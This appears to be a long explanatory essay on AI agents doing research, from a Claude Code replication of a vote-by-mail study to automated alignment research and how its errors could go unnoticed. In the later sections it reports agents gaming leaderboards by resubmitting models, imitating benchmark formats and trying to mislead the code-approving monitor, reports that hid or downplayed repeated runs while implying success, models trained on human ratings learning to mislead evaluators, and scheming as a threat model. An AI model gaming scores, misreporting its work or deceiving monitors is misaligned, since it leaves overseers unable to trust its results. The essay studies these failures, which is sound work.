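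In their 2020 paper, Hall and his co-authors asked whether mailing a ballot to every registered voter helps one party. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had switched to this system in different years, so they could compare the change in counties that switched with the change in counties of the same state that hadn't. Turnout rose by about two percentage points. The Democratic share of the vote rose by 2.9 points in the simplest calculation, but most of that apparent gain came from trends the calculation left out. When each county could follow its own curved trend over time, the rise was only 0.7 points.

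### What the agent had to do

Hall first gave the paper and its files to the ordinary Claude chatbot, which wrote a long set of instructions for Claude Code. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, he said he then did little except tell the agent to continue at the end of each stage.

Claude Code had to reproduce the paper's two main tables from the original dataset. It then had to find out when each California county had adopted the new system, and collect the number of citizens of voting age and the votes for president, governor and senator from 2020 to 2024. Finally, it had to rerun the old calculations on the longer dataset, add new analyses and write the paper. This took less than an hour and cost about $10.

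Straus loosely followed the same instructions without AI. He gathered the data from official websites, an MIT archive and news outlets, wrote his own code, and checked Claude's code line by line, which took several days. In *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall estimates that the extension would take a very skilled graduate student two full days and cost about $1,040. Hall is not neutral, since he co-wrote the original paper, ran the agent and helped write the audit's summary, but Straus did the checking independently of him.

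### What matched and what was missing

*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports that Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly and dated the switch correctly for 29 of 30 California counties. Five of the 30 had switched by 2018, within the period of the original paper, so the real test was the other 25, and Claude got 24 of them right. Its one error was recording Imperial County as having switched by 2024, when the county didn't vote to do so until July 2025. Straus at first made the same mistake because the state's website was confusing, and he corrected it after reading a press release. If he had missed the press release, his dataset and Claude's would have agreed on all 30 counties, and both would have been wrong about Imperial County.

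For the elections that both Claude and Straus collected, their figures for vote share and turnout had correlations above 0.999. But those correlations leave out results that only one of them collected. Claude's dataset lacked 262, or 43 percent, of the 611 new county results that Straus collected. Fifty-eight of these came from California's 2021 vote on recalling its governor. Straus had decided to include that vote, and he and Hall don't count its absence from Claude's data as a mistake. The other 204 came from the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, which the instructions did cover.

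Claude also had the votes and the population figures for 2022 but never calculated that year's turnout.

| Estimated effect, in percentage points | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, Claude's definition | Straus, ballots mailed to all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic vote share, with curved trends | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout, without trends | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
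| County results behind the vote-share estimate | 1,998 | 2,376 | 2,609 | 2,609 |

Filling the gaps changed the main estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, a small change relative to the standard error of 0.3. This was partly luck, because by 2020 every county in Utah and Washington mailed ballots to all voters, so those states no longer had any counties to compare. The same omission in California could have changed the estimate much more.

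The new analyses were worse. Hall asked for a comparison of the effects before and after 2018, but Claude didn't make one. For another analysis, Claude's paper describes a sample of California counties that eventually switched, but the code explicitly includes counties that never did.

### A definition overtaken by a new law

The last column of the table is the most interesting. Claude counted a California county as treated once it had adopted the Voter's Choice Act, a package that includes mail ballots for everyone and some other changes. That was the right rule up to 2018. But in 2020, because of the pandemic, California guaranteed every voter a mail ballot, and it later made this permanent. From then on, Claude's "untreated" counties also mailed ballots to everyone, so comparing them with the treated counties measured the effect of only the other changes in the package.

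When Straus counted all California counties as treated from 2020, the estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.9. Changing the definition moved the estimate about five times as much as correcting Claude's data had. The audit's opening summary compares only the 0.3 and the 0.4, so a reader who stops there will miss the effect of the definition.

Straus also ran the comparison that Claude had skipped, and its results fit this explanation. With curved trends, the effect on turnout was 2.3 points up to 2018 and about 0.5 afterwards. The effect on the Democratic share went from 0.9 to about −1.0. One would expect a small turnout effect after 2018 if the "untreated" counties had the same ballots, though the pandemic election of 2020 was unusual in other ways. The overall estimate of 0.3 or 0.4 averages two periods in which "untreated" meant different things.

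Hall told Grossmann that most research assistants would have done as Claude did, and that only an exceptional one would have pointed out the problem with the instructions. That seems fair. The problem is a failure of construct validity, which even perfect agreement between the two datasets would not have revealed. Straus found it because he was reading about California's election law to build the data.

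### Which errors required going back to the sources

The date for Imperial County is wrong, but nothing in Claude's files looks wrong, and the only way to find the error is to read what the county decided. The same would be true of a mistyped vote total, unless the number was absurd.

The missing elections were easier to find. Someone could have listed every race held in the three states and counted Claude's rows for each within minutes. The equivalent check in a corpus study is to compare the number of articles downloaded for each newspaper and month with the database's own count. The missing turnout figures were visible in the data file, and anyone who read both the text and the code could have seen that they didn't match.

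Hall also asked other AI systems to check the extension carefully. As of February 2026, none had found the missing elections or the wrong county. He hadn't tried many prompts, and he avoided telling the models to check every county because he didn't want to steer them towards errors he already knew about. But a human auditor could normally be told to check every county against its source, so the test may understate what a model could do with a proper checklist.

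Fully auditing the paper by hand takes about as much work as making it by hand, so it removes the savings from using AI. Counting the rows and looking up a random sample of values takes much less work and would probably have caught the missing races, though it might not have caught the one wrong county.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and collecting again

People use "replication" for several different checks, which expose different errors.

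| Check | What the checker takes over from the original | Errors it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerunning the code | Data and code | Missing files, code that fails, printed numbers that differ from the output |
| Rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description | Data | Coding mistakes, choices the paper doesn't mention |
| Collecting the data again | Question and definitions | Missing, miscoded or misread data |

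Human researchers do fairly well on computational reproducibility, which means that the original data and code give the published results. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams organised by the Institute for Replication, a network that rechecks published studies, examined 110 recent papers from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85 percent were computationally reproducible. But about a quarter of the papers contained coding errors, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or the wrong label on the main variable, and rerunning the same code repeats such errors.

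A quarter is probably too low, because only about 30 percent of the papers came with the raw data and the code for cleaning it. Claude's replication also started from the original authors' finished dataset, so it couldn't have found a mistake in how they had assembled the figures for 1996 to 2018.

The teams also tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, and 72 percent of the significant results stayed significant in the same direction. When they changed how the outcome was measured, only 45 percent did. The 45 percent figure is based on 96 estimates, all from economics, but it fits the experience with California, where it also appeared that changing the measurement can change a result more than changing the calculation.

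Agents can now do much of the rebuilding. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, without the code or the results. They hid the results because agents in early trials had often copied them. The three best agents got the sign of an estimate right more than 85 percent of the time, and their estimates fell within the original's 95 percent confidence interval more than 70 percent of the time.

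Most of the failures came from gaps in the papers' descriptions, like those in the immigration study that Claude Code and Codex repeated. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that without that study's code, the agents' samples varied by up to about 1,000 people for each outcome.

For a text collection, rebuilding means labelling the same texts again. Cunningham did this in *Claude Code 15* for a study of how members of Congress have talked about immigration. GPT-4o mini relabelled 304,995 passages from speeches for $10.99. Its labels matched the original classifier's on only 69 percent of the passages, but both sets showed the parties moving sharply apart since the 1970s. The model mostly differed by labelling unclear passages "neutral", and it reversed "pro" and "anti" in only about 4 percent of cases. The trend is therefore not an artefact of one classifier. But both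 classifiers worked from the same passages, so relabelling would not have caught a bias in how the original researchers selected them.

### A dataset with its evidence attached

If collecting the data again is expensive, an agent could at least record where each value came from. Straus and Hall complained that Claude had kept poor records. In *Deep Research on a Loop*, Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure to prevent this and used it to update part of a tax-break database for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries.

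One agent turned the database's 18 informal questions into a strict codebook with 22 fields for each country and six kinds of revenue estimate. A second agent then researched one country at a time. For every answer it had to supply a verbatim quotation, its exact location and a link or page number. If it found nothing, it had to record what it had searched for. The run would have cost about $21 at standard prices.

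The agent filled all 181 cells for legal and institutional questions but only 16 of the 48 for revenue. It was right to leave the other revenue cells empty, because the codebook generally required a country's estimates to come from a single report and year, and many reports didn't cover every tax. The lack of empty cells for the legal and institutional questions is more suspicious. Those questions may have been easy, but a model that tends to guess rather than leave a cell empty would also have filled all 181.

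Afonso and colleagues had planned for another agent to reread the sources and judge whether each quotation supported its value, but they did not run this step. They also did not compare the results with the published database. They acknowledge both omissions and call the exercise a demonstration. It also needs checking whether every filled cell has a quotation, because the run produced 136 evidence records for 197 filled cells. Some records may support several cells, or some cells may have no record.

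Checking quotations would expose invented ones, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. Afonso and colleagues describe an agent that cites local governments' constitutional right to borrow but overlooks a later law restricting it. Claude made this kind of error in California. To catch it, the checker has to look for sources the agent didn't cite.

### People and AI systems looking for errors

The Institute for Replication also directly compared teams working with and without AI, as described in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). During 2024, it randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study,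 look for errors and suggest further tests.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a study's claims) as teams without it. They may have trusted the model too much, but the experiment can't establish the reason. The AI-led teams overlooked real errors but didn't raise significantly more false alarms than the others.

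Across all three groups, the average team missed about 85 percent of the errors the organisers already knew about, so the human teams were not a reliable benchmark. If a single day's review, by people or by a model, finds no errors, that is weak evidence that the study has none.

The models in that experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now very old. Newer agents have largely closed the gap in rerunning code. In Alizadeh and colleagues' *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code reproduced 93 percent of 221 tasks from 54 papers, according to the AI company K-Dense. The tasks came mainly from results known to reproduce, so the figure is flattering and the agent had little chance to show whether it could recognise a bad study. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) finds the same weakness in existing tests generally.

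Nobody seems to have repeated the error-finding contest with newer models, and the other evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. It also cites a panel of nine AI judges that made so many of the same errors that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

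People and models may miss different things. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical analyses found bugs that silently corrupted the calculations. They also found that results typed into a report didn't match the code's output. Human reviewers had raised few of the same points. A model is well suited to comparing every number in a paper with the code's output. In Hall's case, a person had to read county press releases and state law to find the wrong date and the outdated definition.

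## AI agents as alignment researchers

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems safe and well-intentioned. Much of it relies on corpus studies, though the researchers rarely call them that. To measure how often a model deceives people, they put it in hundreds or thousands of situations where a lie would be convenient and keep the transcripts. A second model, the judge, labels each transcript as deceptive or honest, and the share of honest ones becomes a safety score. In the terms of a corpus study, "deception" is the construct, the list of situations is the sampling frame, and the judge's instructions are the codebook.

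Labelling errors can do more harm here than in a study of newspapers, because the researchers train the model and then score it again. Suppose a model lies in 400 of 1,000 situations and the judge catches 90 percent of the lies. Training makes the lies vaguer but no less frequent, and the judge catches only 60 percent of the vaguer lies. The number it finds drops from 360 to 240, so the model seems to have improved by a third. This is called differential error, because the judge's error rate differs between the transcripts from before and after training. Anyone who tries a hundred training methods and keeps the one with the best score may well choose the one that makes lies hardest for the judge to detect.

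### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this kind of work to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

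For each failure, the researchers chose three to five public benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and scoring. Judge models score some of them and simple rules score others. The agents then worked in a loop:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write up the known methods.
2. Five others work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, picks a training method and describes it in a short paper, before there are any results.
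3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, and the agent starts again.

This lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure. Fixing the short paper in advance is a form of pre-registration.

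### Safety headroom

The agents tried to maximise "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 that the training covers:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Suppose training raises a model's scores on three benchmarks from 0.50 to 0.95, from 0.60 to 0.92 and from 0.40 to 0.46. Training has then closed 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps between the starting scores and 1.0. The final figure is the geometric mean of these fractions, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is about 0.42. The ordinary average would be 0.60. If the third benchmark hadn't improved at all, the final figure would be zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

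According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed 85 percent on average across several runs, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. That compares the best result of a long search with an average of first attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did 20 percent better than the best human one, which would put the best human proposal between 60 and 70 percent.

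Twenty-eight researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each and no chance to test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities. The score is a geometric mean, so failing to improve a single benchmark makes it zero, which can easily happen to someone who can't see the scores. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

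They also point out that the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was.

### Held-out tests and a behavioural audit

A fresh test removes this kind of luck. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and in all ten cases the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, which is a good reason to use several.

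The hidden benchmarks make it unlikely that the trained models had merely adapted to the quirks of the visible ones. They can't show that the benchmarks measure the right thing, because the researchers chose each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, that mechanism is a model under pressure saying something it knows to be false. The researchers left out following an instruction to lie because they counted it as a different mechanism. Their definition also doesn't cover misleading people by omitting an awkward fact.

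Some hidden tests are very close to the visible ones. For power seeking, the agents trained against text adventures from a collection called MACHIAVELLI, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. That test can't show whether behaviour in text adventures predicts how an AI agent with access to a company's servers would behave.

Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses and checked that the reference answers were right. This check is better than those in many studies in leading journals, but finding no errors in 25 examples is still compatible with an error rate of up to 12 percent. A check on untrained models also can't detect errors that training introduces, like the vaguer lies above. Detecting those errors requires someone to read responses from before and after training, in random order and without knowing which are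 which.

The next test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The best methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is stronger evidence than the hidden benchmark results, because the situations were new and the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods. But Petri's instructions target the same mechanisms as the benchmarks, so it shares their definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged the answers, and the agents that designed the training were also Claude models, so none of these tests is likely to reveal a blind spot about deception that Claude models share.

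### The check on general abilities

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the researchers also tested knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The paper itself says "largely preserving", and its appendix reports that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

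These methods passed because the check rejected a method only if its 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions, that takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant, and an ordinary significance test would have detected a drop of about 10 points. The ten methods were applied to only five different small models, but if training had no effect, the chance of a fall on all five would still be only about 3 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

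The later paper also narrows some other claims from an earlier version on Anthropic's blog. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the earlier version, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later paper refers to "pre-specified" benchmarks instead, and its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The new wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and wrote the definitions behind them.

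### The trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic hopes that a model may one day align its stronger successor. As a first test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data and had to address all ten failures together. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

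Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65 percent is the best of more than 50 results on that test. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure, but the normal procedure also has to deal with everything outside the ten failures. The trial shows that a weaker model can quickly raise a stronger one's score on a known test. A fairer comparison would score both versions of Opus on new situations, with a judge from another company.

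### How much depends on the judge

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much a safety score depends on the judge. Messing had three models judge 141 answers by four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using five versions of the judging instructions.

| Source of variation in the average score | Share |
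| --- | --- |
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Answers differ within a category of hazard | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions by itself | under 0.5% |

A researcher who tried five wordings with one judge would therefore miss most of the problem. The judges agreed on the great majority of answers, which were plainly safe, but disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was good enough. Their disagreement is partly a question about the codebook. Camuffo and colleagues recommend going back to the concept or the scoring rules when models keep disagreeing, whereas averaging the judges' scores would only produce a compromise.

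An ordinary confidence interval ignores all this because it accounts only for the number of answers. In simplified form, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between answers / number of answers) + (variance between judges / number of judges)

More answers shrink only the first part. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between answers and 0.03 between judges, and the researcher uses one judge. With 100 answers, the usual standard error is 0.03 and the true one is 0.042, so a "95 percent" interval contains the right value about 83 percent of the time. With 10,000 answers, the usual standard error falls to 0.003 but the true one is still 0.03, so the interval contains the right value only about 15 percent of the time. Messing found a milder version of this pattern in comparisons of chatbots. The intervals were about right with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000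 they contained the target value only 78 percent of the time. Using three judges and three wordings would have roughly halved the standard error of the AILuminate score, at nine times the cost.

Some of this uncertainty matters less for Chen and colleagues' results, because they used the same scoring before and after training. A judge that is too strict by the same amount both times still measures the gain correctly, but it overstates how much room the model had to improve. If a strict judge scores a model at 0.4 before training and 0.8 after, the method has closed 67 percent of the gap to a perfect score. If a more lenient judge gives 0.5 and 0.9, the gain is still 0.4, but the method has closed 80 percent of the gap.

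The more serious error occurs when a judge is too lenient toward the trained model in particular. Messing's analysis can't detect this because it doesn't separate how each judge rates each model. As he notes, it also can't show which judge is right or whether the test covers the concept, so researchers still need texts labelled by people.

### Research without a fixed score

In all of Anthropic's experiments, people chose the problem and the measure of success before the agents started. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left most of those decisions to the agents. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of credit for running models and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers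 who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

The first question was whether a language model's personality can be measured and controlled as a position in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to use features specific to these models to design an alarm that goes off when new data make them less accurate.

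The agents did all of the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well at raising safety scores. This suggests that having a good measure of success supplied in advance explains much of the difference in results, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

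*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an in-between case, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training technique themselves but could measure their progress with a fixed score. The researchers judged success against a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at best 35 percent of that method's gain, or 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Fable achieved no real improvement, yet both models wrote reports that implied success.

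### The reviewers' objections by step

The objections can be sorted by the steps of a study, with measurement standing for the labelling step.

| Step | Personality paper | Alarm paper | Epoch AI's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | Traits picked by hand, and no clear use for the "trait space" | Recommended alarm doesn't use the special features the question asked about | – |
| Sample | Small sets of training texts written for the purpose | Mostly artificial changes to the data, with only two real datasets | – |
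| Measurement | Traits measured by counting typical words | Home-made copy of a rival method, though the original code was public | Score ignored slower training |
| Analysis | Choices apparently made after seeing results | Two incompatible descriptions of the alarm | Near-identical runs repeated until one did well |
| Claim | Little practical value shown | A few failed attempts presented as proof that nothing works | Existing ideas presented as new |

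The word count in the personality paper clearly lacks construct validity. The agent trained a model on cheerful texts, for example, and then measured the model's cheerfulness by the share of its words that were on a list of cheerful words. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this "potentially circular", because a model can learn the vocabulary without the trait.

The worst fault in the alarm paper was its conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work, which the agent drew after several such signals had failed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The six-day task may have encouraged the error by requiring a paper, so the agent couldn't simply report that it had failed.

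Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's. Some of the organisers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the reviewers' objections are specific enough for others to check, and a second attempt at the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses.

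All these models now have successors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but had probably memorised the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra based its solution on that method without mentioning it.

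### Runs that are hard to study

To check such work, a person first has to find out what the agents did. Chen and colleagues ended up with 1,601 methods, which grew more complicated as the runs went on. Descriptions of such methods are often hard to follow. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents to rewrite papers that were "inscrutable", and Nguyen still could not quickly tell what mattered in the one he reviewed. One remedy would be to give a second agent the description without the code and score what it builds. If the method no longer works, the description has left out something important.

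Agents also learn to exploit noise. When the same model gets a slightly different score each time, an agent can easily move up a leaderboard by resubmitting it. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the record of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. In others, it had imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that approves the code. None of the 39 was the final method reported for any of the failures. Fable did much the same in Epoch AI's experiment, describing its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

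The count of 39 also comes from a corpus study, in which one Claude model labelled another's records. Claude reviewed in full only the records that the first scan had flagged, so the count excludes any cases the scan missed. Even if a person read 100 randomly chosen unflagged records and found no cheating, there could still be about 47 more cases, which is more than the monitor found.

Researchers can also ask an agent what it is trying to achieve, preferably in a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the run. The answer may be false, and the question may prompt a better-sounding goal, so it helps to compare the answer with what the agent submitted before and after the question. A researcher's own impression isn't much more reliable. Someone who believes a run went well will probably ask an AI to search the logs for successes, and someone who has dismissed the run may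 overlook its useful parts.

Checking the finished paper is a poor substitute for checking the logs. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a test in which 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects, and points out the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### What scores and expert readers caught

In Anthropic's study, a fixed score quickly showed that most of the agents' ideas didn't work, and the hidden benchmarks would have exposed improvements that depended on a single test. In the alarm paper, the agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar hidden test on real data would have revealed this weakness without an expert.

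Agents like Anthropic's would have made the personality paper worse if the word count had been the official score. They could have spent 48 hours teaching models to use more cheerful words, and the leaderboard would have shown steady progress. A hidden test with a different list of cheerful words would probably have shown progress too. The reviewer noticed the problem because he asked what the word count meant.

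In Epoch AI's experiment, the researchers also had to check the work behind the score. They read the transcripts and compared the methods with earlier work, and found that Fable's improvement came from repeated runs and that Sol deserved less than half of its measured gain.

AI reviewers could do some of this reading. The agents in the open-ended experiment had to send their drafts to other models for criticism, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One review of the alarm paper said that failing with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's main point. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They needed to start again, and they still had more than half of their credit for running models.

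The AI reviewers may be worse at telling good papers from bad than these reviews suggest. The agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but both papers were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A simple test would be to add the two human-written papers, anonymized, and see whether the AI reviewers rate them higher.

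## The argument that errors in automated alignment research will go unnoticed

In the experiments described so far, somebody eventually noticed the agents' errors. A reviewer asked what a word count meant, or a researcher read the logs. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people may no longer catch such errors as agents take over more of alignment research. All four work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They worry that the agents' research could look convincing, pass human review and lead a company to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe.

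Their argument assumes that no agent is sabotaging the research, as a scheming agent might. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, since the researchers would then know that they had failed.

### From single results to a safety assessment

The argument concerns a plan that proceeds one generation of models at a time. People first satisfy themselves that the current agents aren't scheming. Those agents then help with research on the next, more capable model. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. The estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the models given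 a 99 percent chance of being safe should be safe.

Researchers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. This raises a question of construct validity about how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about a model that controls a company's servers.

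Bowkis and colleagues call such questions "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear criteria for a right answer and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is hard to write down what makes it one. Human judgement was much less reliable about the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it without good evidence, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to give it up.

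A single piece of research can be wrong because an agent trained on flawed human judgements tends to reproduce the flaws, and its reviewers may share them. An assessment that combines many pieces of research can also be wrong, even when each is sound within its stated uncertainty, because whoever combines the results may treat them as independent when they aren't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personalities, so all ten would be wrong if the theory were false.

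Errors that don't involve sabotage are already common in agents' papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the test in which 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects. They found that overt cheating, such as typing in a result instead of computing it, was very rare. They also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the agent's files for each reported number would miss 87 to 95 percent of these errors, because the number does appear in the files.

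People make such mistakes too, and in most fields later experiments expose them. But an overoptimistic safety assessment may stay uncorrected until the model has caused harm. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors may also be harder to find than human ones, and some evidence supports three of these reasons.

### Approval, shared errors and volume

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, which reduces only the mistakes that raters catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward of this kind learned to persuade evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, which makes the problem harder to detect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026)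 reports that a detector trained on deliberately misleading answers did not work on these unintended ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80 percent of its replies got the top rating. In one test, all four kinds of misleading language became more common, including paltering (misleading people with true statements).

These experiments show that optimisation for approval can hide errors, but not how often it does so in alignment research. The agents' open-ended research projects are mild evidence against the argument. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a better story, although 7 of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. The researchers also found five cases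 in which the lead agent's helpers had invented or misreported results, and the lead agent had caught all five. However, the researchers could count only the misrepresentations they noticed, and the argument is about those that reviewers miss.

The evidence for shared errors is stronger. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from small open models carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, so voting hardly helped.

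*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers doesn't solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that errors in these readings had a correlation of 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for errors in written answers.

Bowkis and colleagues are comparing AI with human researchers, though, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly human alignment researchers' errors correlate. Those researchers read the same papers and follow the same trends, so their errors may correlate too. In the immigration study, Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as people's, while Codex's were more uniform.

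Volume alone is a weaker reason to expect errors to go unnoticed. Agents produce more research, and people under pressure to review it quickly will probably miss more errors, but human review was never very thorough. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. A large body of research also makes shared flaws harder to trace, because the number of pairs of papers that might share one grows from 45 among ten papers to 499,500 among 1,000. Nobody has shown how much this matters in practice.

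### Unfamiliar mistakes and arguments beyond people

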